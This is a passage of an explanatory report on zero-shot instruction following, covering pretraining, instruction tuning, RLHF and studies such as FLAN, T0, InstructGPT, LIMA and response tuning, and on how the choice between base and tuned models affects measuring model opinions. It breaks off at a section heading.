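# Zero-shot instruction following, and the choice between base and instruction-tuned models when measuring beliefs and values

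## Base models, instructions and questions without examples

Zero-shot instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out a task from a written instruction alone, with no solved examples in the prompt. Developers first train a model to continue text, which produces a base model with little of this ability. They then train it further on pairs of instructions and responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model. The further training can also change how the model responds to questions about politics, morals and matters of fact. Researchers measuring a model's beliefs or values therefore have to choose between two models that share most of their training but may give different answers.

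### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce writing, software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can take the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), in which case the same prompt gives different text on different runs. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

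$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize this product over a huge collection of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages.

Nothing in a base model's training objective marks a request as something to fulfil. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, use the example prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A base model may well continue it with a request for a cake recipe, since requests on the web often appear in lists with other requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the same explanation, that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different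 task from doing what a user wants. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, which is a sensible prediction of what would come next on a page.

Hewitt and colleagues also compared two base models of about 7 billion parameters, each with its own instruction-tuned version, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges which of two responses is better. The base models won 2.4% and 4.7% of the comparisons, whereas models of equal quality would each win 50%.

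Those are older models, and newer base models can answer many questions without examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, a 2026 comparison on maths and medical calculation, reports that the base version of Qwen3-8B solved 97.65% of grade-school maths problems without examples and 92.95% with them. The scoring was lenient, because a problem counted as solved if any of twenty attempts was correct. Examples still raised a smaller Llama model's score from 56.71% to 73.92%.

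The training data may explain part of this. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately added instruction data and written-out reasoning late in base training to prepare the model for later training. The objective at that stage is still next-token prediction, so the result counts as a base model, but it has been trained on many instructions followed by answers. "Base" refers to a stage of production, and models differ in how much instruction data they have been trained on by then.

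### Asking with and without examples

Brown and colleagues defined the standard ways of posing a task. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the new question, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, which was as many as fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, so the examples affect the answer only as part of the text the model continues.

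Here is an invented survey question as a zero-shot prompt:

> Answer the survey question with yes or no. Should voting be compulsory? Answer:

And here it is as a few-shot prompt:

> Should shops open on Sundays? Answer: yes. Should cities ban cars from their centres? Answer: no. Should voting be compulsory? Answer:

The few-shot version sets up a pattern that makes a one-word answer likely, even from a model not trained to follow instructions. Brown and colleagues saw this effect on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the prompt shows that exactly one word should follow, so a base model also gives probability to longer continuations that are good English. Fill-in-the-blank examples removed this ambiguity, and accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% few-shot. With a single example, accuracy was lower than zero-shot,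 at 72.5%, perhaps because one example does not establish a pattern. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) suggests that zero-shot results are weak because a bare instruction looks unlike most pretraining text.

Examples are a problem for opinion questions because, unlike arithmetic problems, these have no correct answers. Whoever writes the examples has to choose the opinions in them, and those in the prompt above already suggest a respondent who likes Sunday shopping and wants to keep the cars.

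A researcher can also present the question as part of a document that would naturally continue with an answer. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emulate or Estimate?* with questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a large survey of US adults. They gave base models the start of an interview transcript, in which the interviewer asks "How would you describe your household's financial situation?" and the text breaks off after the participant's label. To get a Democrat's answer, they inserted an earlier exchange in which the participant states that affiliation. The post-trained versions of the same models got a direct instruction to simulate a survey participant, followed by the question. The transcript format let the base models answer without solved examples, though only 79% to 87% of their free-text answers, depending on the model, were clear enough to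 match to one of the survey's options.

### What instruction tuning rewards

Instruction tuning continues the training of a base model on a set of *k* instructions, each with a response that the developers want to see. Wei and colleagues did it with 62 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, and their model, FLAN, improved even on kinds of task that they had held back. Hewitt and colleagues define the quantity to minimise, the loss, as an average over the pairs:

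$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(-\log p_\theta(r_j\mid s_j)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *s* for an instruction, *r* for its paired response, and *j* for the index of the pair. The term −log *p* is zero when the model gives the response a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Since a response's probability is a product over its tokens, its loss is a sum over them. The instruction's tokens add nothing to the loss because they serve only as the condition.

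The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the written response after its instruction. It has no separate term for truth or sincerity. Suppose the training set contains "Should voting be compulsory?" with a response arguing for yes. The loss would fall in the same way if the response had argued for no or said that reasonable people disagree. Whatever the model learns about voting at this stage comes from the choice of responses.

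The model also needs a signal for where the instruction stops and the response starts, and a chat template provides it. The template is a fixed set of markers around the text. In the format that Hewitt and colleagues used, the pieces come in this order:

| Piece of the sequence | During instruction tuning | When a researcher asks a question |
|---|---|---|
| Marker for the start of the text | in the data | software adds it |
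| Marker that opens the user's turn | in the data | software adds it |
| "Should voting be compulsory?" | in the data, as the condition | the researcher writes it |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | in the data | software adds it |
| The response | in the data, as the target | the model generates it |
| Marker for the end of the text | in the data | the model generates it, and output stops |

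The wording of the markers seems to matter little, as long as the model is used with the same markers it was trained on. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" in the markers with the letters A and B, their conclusions did not change. Using another model's template can break this match, because developers choose different markers. *Know When To Fold 'Em*, a 2026 paper on synthetic data, lists five released models' templates, each in a different format. One uses the words "User" and "Assistant" with colons.

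Base and instruction-tuned models are hard to compare fairly. If both get the same raw text, the instruction-tuned model has to work outside the format it was tuned on. If each gets the format that suits it, the prompts differ as well as the models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a 2026 study of 41 models, used the same raw text for both types in its main experiment to keep the wording constant. Because this might have disadvantaged the tuned models, the study then retested 21 of them using each model's own template. Reporting both results is probably the best available approach.

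### The other stages of post-training

Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after pretraining, and instruction tuning is usually only the start. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, its first widely used instruction-following model, describes the classic sequence. People wrote demonstrations of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using the loss above. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. People then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model would score highly.

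Later recipes vary the steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model to make the chosen one more probable relative to the other. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers from the model and compares their rewards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that when most of the sampled answers to an opinion question pick the same option, their rewards hardly differ and the model learns little from GRPO, whereas with DPO it can still learn from the fixed pairs. Two developers could therefore use the same opinions in post-training but end up with different models because they used different methods.

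Released "instruct" models usually combine these stages. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct is an unusually well-documented example. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a 2026 study of its checkpoints, its supervised stage used about 2.2 million examples and started from a sibling model already trained to write long chains of reasoning, rather than from the base model. Training on about 260,000 preference pairs came next, followed by reinforcement learning. A comparison between Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Instruct therefore measures the combined effect of all this training, not the effect of instruction tuning in the narrow sense.

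Separating the effects of the training stages requires a saved copy of the model after each one. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six pairs of base and post-trained models on telling human-written from AI-written text. Only two pairs had checkpoints from each stage, so Laubrock could trace a change in answers to supervised fine-tuning only in those two. Researchers cannot compare some models with their base versions at all, because the base versions have not been released. Ettinger and colleagues note this about Qwen 3 32B, and Grief-Albert and colleagues about frontier models.

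### Three ways to read an answer

After choosing a model and a prompt, the researcher still needs a readout, a rule that turns the model's output into a score. The table applies the three readouts in common use to the voting question, with made-up numbers for a single model.

| Readout | What the researcher scores | Made-up output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | the next token after a prompt that lists "A. Yes" and "B. No" | A: 0.12; B: 0.08; all other tokens: 0.80 | yes, at 60% (0.12 ÷ 0.20) |
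| Sentence probability | "Voting should be compulsory" against "Voting should not be compulsory" | perplexity of 100 against 63 | no |
| Generated text | 100 sampled answers, which a person or another model then classifies | 30 agree, 15 disagree, 55 do neither | yes, at 67% of the usable answers |

Measuring option probability takes little compute and gives an exact figure, but in this example the options received only a fifth of the model's probability, and the rest went to tokens that don't answer the question. The method is also subject to option-order bias, a tendency to favour an answer for its position or label, so Grief-Albert and colleagues relied on generated text instead. Wei and colleagues describe another flaw that appears when the options are words. If a model gives "yes" 0.20, "definitely" 0.12 and "no" 0.25, a rule that looks only at "yes" and "no" returns "no", although agreement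 has more total probability. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt, as they did, reduces the problem.

Sentence probability does away with the question altogether, so it requires no skill at following instructions. The researcher feeds in each statement separately and computes its perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

which is lower when the model finds the words more predictable on average. The averaging can decide the result. Take each word as one token, and let the four-word statement have a total probability of one in a hundred million and the five-word statement one in a billion. The shorter statement is ten times as probable, yet the longer one has the lower perplexity (about 63) and wins. Common phrasing can also make a sentence predictable whatever its content.

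Generated text is closest to what a user would see, but its weak point is the classification. Grief-Albert and colleagues had a language model sort the answers, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 74% of a sample of 200. In the made-up case, the 67% also leaves out the 55 answers that took no side.

The method used to read a model's answers affects how different base and instruction-tuned models appear to be. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 models on almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on generated answers rose steeply with model size, while accuracy based on sentence probability rose slowly and was nearly the same for both kinds of model. Generated answers became the more accurate of the two at a much smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Scoring the options inside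 the original question gave results similar to those for generated answers. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the methods are not interchangeable. Their questions all had right answers, so the result may not carry over to opinions, but it would be rash to assume that the methods agree better on those.

A base model often gives no readable answer to a plain question, and the framing or examples added to get one may influence what it says. An instruction-tuned model answers plain questions, but its training has made some answers more likely than others. When the two models disagree, the scores alone do not show whether the cause is the prompt, the method of extracting answers, the base model's weakness at answering questions, or a real change in the belief or value being measured.

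## How training on some tasks carries over to others

Instruction tuning would be of little use if a model could only follow the instructions in its training data. In 2021, Wei and colleagues tested whether the training carries over to types of tasks that were left out of it. Their experiment with FLAN, now an old model, is still one of the cleanest on the question because today's training sets cover so many tasks that it is hard to find one they leave out.

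### How FLAN separated familiar tasks from new ones

Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens. They grouped their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by task type, such as translation, summarization, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which present the same example with differently worded instructions. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a sentiment dataset might also supply requests to write a film review.

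One cluster was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Here is an invented item in one of FLAN's inference templates:

> The ferry left Dover at noon with forty passengers on board.
>
> Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Fewer than fifty passengers were on the ferry"?
>
> OPTIONS: Yes / It's impossible to say / No

LaMDA-PT, the base model, did badly with prompts phrased as instructions. When Wei and colleagues gave it the sentence "The dog runs." and asked for a French translation, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". They therefore tested it with the prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3, which look more like ordinary text and end in a cue such as "answer:".

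Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data contained nothing from its whole cluster, because testing FLAN on new examples from a familiar dataset would have shown little about transfer. They tested inference with a copy of LaMDA-PT tuned on the other clusters, leaving out paraphrase detection as well because it is so similar. They tested translation with another copy, tuned without translation. FLAN is therefore a set of models, one for each held-out cluster. Each copy trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, which is about 246 million tokens, or a ten-thousandth of the pretraining text.

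Wei and colleagues acknowledge that grouping tasks into clusters takes judgement, and some of the clusters are similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, belongs to reading comprehension, so it stayed in the training data when they held out the inference cluster. One of BoolQ's templates begins "Can we conclude that" and ends with a list of options, so the inference test probably measures transfer to a new kind of question in a partly familiar form.

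### What FLAN gained

In zero-shot tests, FLAN beat GPT-3, the larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. This count uses the template that did best on a small labelled development set, which someone with a truly new task would not have. GPT-3 also had different pretraining, so comparing FLAN with its own base model better isolates the effect of tuning. The table shows this comparison for four datasets, with FLAN's scores averaged over templates.

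| Dataset and task | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| WMT '14, French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| ANLI R2, inference | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| StoryCloze, choosing a story's ending | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

The translation scores are BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the others are percentages correct. On sentiment, the base model scored near chance, but five examples in the prompt raised its score to 92.3%. It could evidently do the task already, and instruction tuning elicited that ability about as well as the examples did. French translation shows the same pattern. On ANLI, examples did not help the base model, while tuning added four points.

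Tasks already phrased as text continuation mostly gained little from instruction tuning. HellaSwag, for example, gives the start of a paragraph and asks which of four endings comes next. Models already learn to do this in pretraining, so an instruction to do it is largely redundant. FLAN scored 56.4% on HellaSwag and its base model scored 57.0%. On Winogrande, which tests what a word in a sentence refers to, the scores were 67.3% and 68.3%. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets of this sort. The explanation is incomplete, though, because StoryCloze also asks for a continuation and FLAN gained almost 13 points on it.

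*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a similar split when it compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models on two small grammar tasks. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", a task close to ordinary pretraining text. The instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are", which required some arithmetic in this test. The base models could do the arithmetic, since they still produced the right number after being given the wrong verb, but they failed to use it when choosing the verb.

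### Which parts of the training mattered

Wei and colleagues then held out inference, commonsense reasoning and general-knowledge questions, and tuned models on one to seven of the remaining clusters. The average score on the held-out tasks rose as they added clusters and had not levelled off at seven, though sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised performance by almost 10%. Extra templates for the same dataset made hardly any difference. This surprised them because they had written ten per dataset to stop the model from depending on a particular wording.

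Instruction tuning substantially improved performance on held-out tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it in models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning some 40 tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also tested whether the instructions were needed, or whether practice on many tasks would have been enough. One version of the model was tuned only on inputs and outputs, so "The dog runs." was followed directly by "Le chien court." This model got ordinary instructions at test time, because the inputs alone would not have specified the task. It averaged 37.3 over four held-out clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. Another version was tuned with the name of the task and dataset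 before each input, and it averaged 46.6 when tested with instructions and 47.0 when tested with names.

The base model's published zero-shot scores average about 38 over the same datasets, so tuning without any instructions produced no average gain, and tuning with dataset names produced about half of FLAN's gain. The comparison is rough because the base model was given GPT-3's prompts and the average mixes BLEU with accuracy. The result is also specific to this kind of data. Hewitt and colleagues later got models to follow instructions by training them on responses alone.

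The instructions don't have to be well written. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models on 122,806 examples after damaging some or all of the instructions. They removed common function words, introduced misspellings, or shuffled, deleted, replaced or inserted about a quarter of the words. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, after tuning on clean instructions and 66.2% after tuning on damaged ones. Scores didn't rise steadily with the amount of damage, however, since the model scored 62.7% when half the instructions were damaged. These results don't contradict FLAN's ablation, which removed the instructions, because a damaged instruction keeps most of its words.

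FLAN remained sensitive to how an instruction was worded. On CommitmentBank, a small inference dataset, it averaged 64.1% with a standard deviation of 14.7 points across templates. Putting solved examples in the prompt raised the average to 82.6% and cut the standard deviation to 4.4 points. The test set has only 56 items, which exaggerates the variation, but adding examples reduced the spread in every task cluster that Wei and colleagues tested. FLAN also failed at some very simple requests. When asked to answer a question in Danish, for example, it translated the question into Danish.

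### T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, ran a similar experiment at the same time with a much smaller model, T0. It has 11 billion parameters and an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network processes the input and another generates the output. Thirty-six contributors wrote the prompts, and the organisers encouraged them to vary the style. Sanh and colleagues held four kinds of task out of the main model's training at once: inference, coreference, sentence completion and deciding which sense of a word is meant. For each dataset, they reported the median score over all prompts rather than the score for the best one. By that measure, T0 equalled or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

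Some of T0's results differ from FLAN's. Training on more prompts per dataset raised T0's median score and made the model less sensitive to wording. T0 also improved on its base model on every held-out dataset, including those for sentence completion and coreference, where FLAN had gained little. The difference in gains may be due to the starting models. T0 was built from T5, which was trained mainly to fill gaps in text, with a much shorter period of ordinary next-token training, so T5 probably had more room to improve on continuation tasks than FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT.

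Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, increased the variety of tasks and the detail of the instructions. Their collection has 1,616 tasks of 76 types, with definitions averaging 56.6 words, compared with 8.2 for FLAN's instructions. They held out 12 types and removed any training task built from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training. Their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, had to write out its answers, whereas FLAN and T0 could be scored on classification tasks by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. By default its prompt contained the definition and two solved examples, so its main results are few-shot in this report's terms.

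### InstructGPT and what people ask for

These projects all relied on research datasets with short, checkable answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers. They hired about 40 contractors, known as labelers, to write model responses and judge outputs. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts. For the preference stage, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on every pair within a ranking. For a prompt *x*, a preferred output *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected output *y<sub>l</sub>*, the loss is

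$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here *r* is the reward, a single number, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two outputs have equal rewards, the reward model gives a 50% chance that a labeler prefers the first. A lead of one point makes it about 73%. Training widens the gap in the direction that the labelers chose.

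In the last stage the model generates a response and receives the reward minus a penalty:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the response's probability under the current model with its probability under the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce odd text that happens to score well with the reward model. The final InstructGPT recipe also included some ordinary next-token training, because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

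Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt that encouraged it to follow instructions. This was a strong baseline, since two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt. The test prompts came from customers whose data Ouyang and colleagues had not used in training, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had originally written for GPT-3. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, so much of its appeal came from the preference stage rather than from instruction tuning in the narrow sense.

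Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the research datasets consist largely of classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Yet when Wang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the much smaller Tk-Instruct on their own 119 held-out English tasks, Tk-Instruct won by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. Each model did better on requests that resembled its own training data and were judged by a standard that suited it. Both models transferred to unseen tasks, but transfer was stronger for tasks close to the training set.

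InstructGPT's training also carried over to some requests unlike most of its training data. That data was more than 96% English and contained little code, but the model could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. For anyone measuring values, the source of the reward matters as much as how widely the training carries over. Ouyang and colleagues state that the training fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Those labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

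### Small models and current pipelines

FLAN's finding about small models has not held up as a general rule. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The tuned models also won nearly every comparison among the 7-billion-parameter pairs that Hewitt and colleagues tested. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tuning helped the small models most on Math-500, a set of harder maths problems. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters went from 29.0% to 67.2%, and SmolLM-3B went from 72.0% to 86.2%.

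None of these results comes from repeating FLAN's experiment, which held out whole clusters of tasks. Developers now commonly train models on maths, so the Math-500 gains may come from that training rather than carry over from other tasks. Tuning can clearly make a small model more useful, but it is less clear whether tuning one of today's small models only on FLAN's data would improve its performance on FLAN's held-out tasks.

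Current pipelines make that question harder to study. Olmo 3's developers, who documented their pipeline openly, added instruction data near the end of pretraining and started the supervised stage from a reasoning model instead of the base model. They used 2.2 million examples in that stage, about 170 times as many as InstructGPT's developers did. Preference data has not grown in the same way. Olmo 3 used about 260,000 pairs, while InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would have supplied roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million, since ranking four to nine outputs per prompt yields 6 to 36 pairs.

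FLAN's design needed a base model with little training on instructions and a type of task missing from the tuning data. Olmo 3 Base doesn't meet the first condition, and the second is hard to guarantee with so much tuning data. If Olmo 3 Instruct does better than Olmo 3 Base at some task, the comparison alone cannot show whether the improvement came from training on other tasks or on that task itself.

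### How far the advantage depends on the test

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues challenge the assumption that instruction-tuned models are more capable than their base models. They compared eight pairs, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the larger base models scored much higher than their instruction-tuned counterparts when the prompt contained no examples. With eight examples, the gap nearly disappeared or reversed.

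| Model | Tuned, no examples | Base, no examples | Tuned, eight examples | Base, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.84 | 86.50 | 85.82 | 83.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.02 | 97.72 | 97.42 | 96.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.15 | 90.82 | 91.51 | 95.37 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.63 | 98.86 | 95.83 | 97.88 |

Comparing these numbers requires some care. The scoring again allowed twenty attempts per problem, but the base and tuned models made their attempts differently. The base models started each attempt with a different first token, which makes the answers more varied. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that the twenty attempts are often nearly identical. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on one attempt, twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time, but twenty identical attempts would succeed only 20% of the time.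 Munjal and colleagues leave a test with identical sampling to future work.

The tuned models' scores are also hard to believe as a measure of arithmetic. Without examples, the smallest tuned model solved 84.84% of the problems, while the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 solved only 67.63%. The tuned models had to return their working and answer in a fixed JSON format, whereas a separate small model extracted the answers from the base models' free text. Trouble with the JSON format would explain why eight examples helped the large tuned models so much, though the published results don't establish this.

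Prompt wording and the choice of grader also had large effects. On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, adding "Let's think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the tuned Kimi-K2 from 38.01% to 70.11%. Its base version scored 76.22%. Base models outscored their tuned versions in six of the eight MedCalc comparisons, but the base results for SmolLM-3B and Llama 3 3B are identical in six of seven categories, which may be an error in the table. On Math-500, the Qwen3-14B base model led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 points under another grading the same outputs.

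By contrast, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested six pairs of models on their knowledge of real-world statistical distributions, and the instruction-tuned model did at least as well as its base model in every pair. All the models did poorly, so the result is limited evidence about ability. The safest reading of the 2026 study is that a tuned model's advantage can shrink or reverse depending on the prompt, the sampling and the grader. The same effects can distort answers to questions about values, which have no answer key to check against. If a trillion-parameter model loses to a tiny one at school arithmetic, a researcher will suspect the test, but they could easily mistake an equally distorted score on a political survey for the model's opinion.

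## Whether instruction tuning teaches an ability or brings one out

Wei and colleagues showed that instruction tuning helps with kinds of task missing from the tuning data, but their results don't establish whether tuning creates this ability or brings out one that the base model gained in pretraining but didn't show. If tuning mostly adds something new, a tuned model's replies are poor evidence about its base model. If it mostly brings out what was already there, they might be good evidence, though the last part of this section gives a reason to doubt this for opinions.

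### Two hypotheses and what they predict

The first hypothesis is that a base model lacks the connection between an instruction and a fitting response, and tuning teaches it. The second is that the base model learned the connection from its pretraining text but gives good responses so little probability that it rarely writes one. Tuning then only has to raise that probability, which researchers call eliciting the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same distinction between creation, which expands the set of behaviours a model can reach, and elicitation, which makes behaviours already within reach more likely.

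*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known version of the idea that instruction tuning brings out an existing ability. "Alignment" here means post-training in general. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. The web contains jokes, quarrels, adverts and helpful explanations, and on this view post-training mainly gets the model to write in the style of the helpful explanations.

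If instruction tuning brings out an ability the base model already has, a small number of examples should be enough. Training that never shows which response belongs to which instruction should work too, and the base model should already favour the right response on tests that don't require it to write one. If tuning teaches the ability, training without the pairing should fail, and performance should keep rising as examples are added. These explanations can't be separated perfectly, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so any base model could in principle produce the right response. Saying that it already has the ability therefore has to mean something like "the ability can be brought out with little effort", and people can disagree about how little.

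### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They chose varied prompts and kept the responses in one helpful style.

Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had been through preference training, 65% of the time. LIMA also beat a copy of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements. Most of those prompts had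 a rough counterpart in the training data, so they also read responses to 20 prompts that had none, and 16 of those met the requirements.

This shows that a small amount of training can be enough, but not that the training taught nothing, since a capable learner might pick up a new skill from 1,000 good examples. The prompts were also mostly open requests for advice, explanation or writing, where style counts for a lot. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared small selected datasets with the full set on a stricter test, IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The small sets improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the full set was better on IFEval. Precise compliance seems to depend on having seen many kinds of instruction.

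### Which tokens tuning changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of tuning by comparing a tuned model with its base model token by token. They generated a response from the tuned model by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the response so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token by probability. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

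Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. Shifted positions made up less than 8% in each of the three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models examined. The tokens at shifted positions were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", along with words that begin a warning or a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. The two models differed most at the start of a response and grew more alike as it went on.

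Lin and colleagues concluded that the base model contains the knowledge needed to answer but needs help answering in the right style. To test this, they wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt that describes how an assistant behaves and gives as few as three examples in that style. In their evaluation, strong base models with URIAL matched or beat the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

The token counts can make the two models seem more alike than they are, though, because the base model is always continuing a text that the tuned model started and so benefits from every earlier change. Hewitt and colleagues add that a weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and it could still be very hard to say which of the other 5% to change, and how. The problem is worse for opinions. In a 100-token answer on compulsory voting, one "not" may reverse the position,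 so two models could agree on 99 tokens and give opposite answers.

### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning depends on pairing instructions with responses, using a method they call response tuning. They replaced every instruction in the LIMA data (1,030 examples in their copy) with an empty string and kept the instruction-tuning loss otherwise unchanged. The model learns what a good response looks like without seeing the instructions that the responses answer. At test time it receives ordinary instructions.

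The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned version, while the base model won 2.4%. The response-tuned OLMo-7B won 43.7%. Some training responses restate the question in their opening words, which might have revealed the instructions that response tuning leaves out. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 find and rewrite the 99 responses that did this, and OLMo-7B's win rate was almost unchanged at 43.3%.

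An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently found much the same with newer models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral) and three datasets. With GPT-4 as the judge, their response-tuned Llama model won about 40% of comparisons with the ordinary version. Human judges called 72% to 82% of comparisons ties, depending on the dataset, and preferred the ordinary version in most of the rest. An and colleagues read the losses and found that the ordinary version's responses were often in a format better suited to the request. They also removed the instructions from the URIAL prompt, leaving only sample responses, and base models did about as well as before.

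Training on instructions paired with responses helps mostly by making the model better at matching the format of its answer to the request. A model trained without this pairing still answers the question it was asked, and it can only have learned to do that in pretraining.

### Ranking a response without writing it

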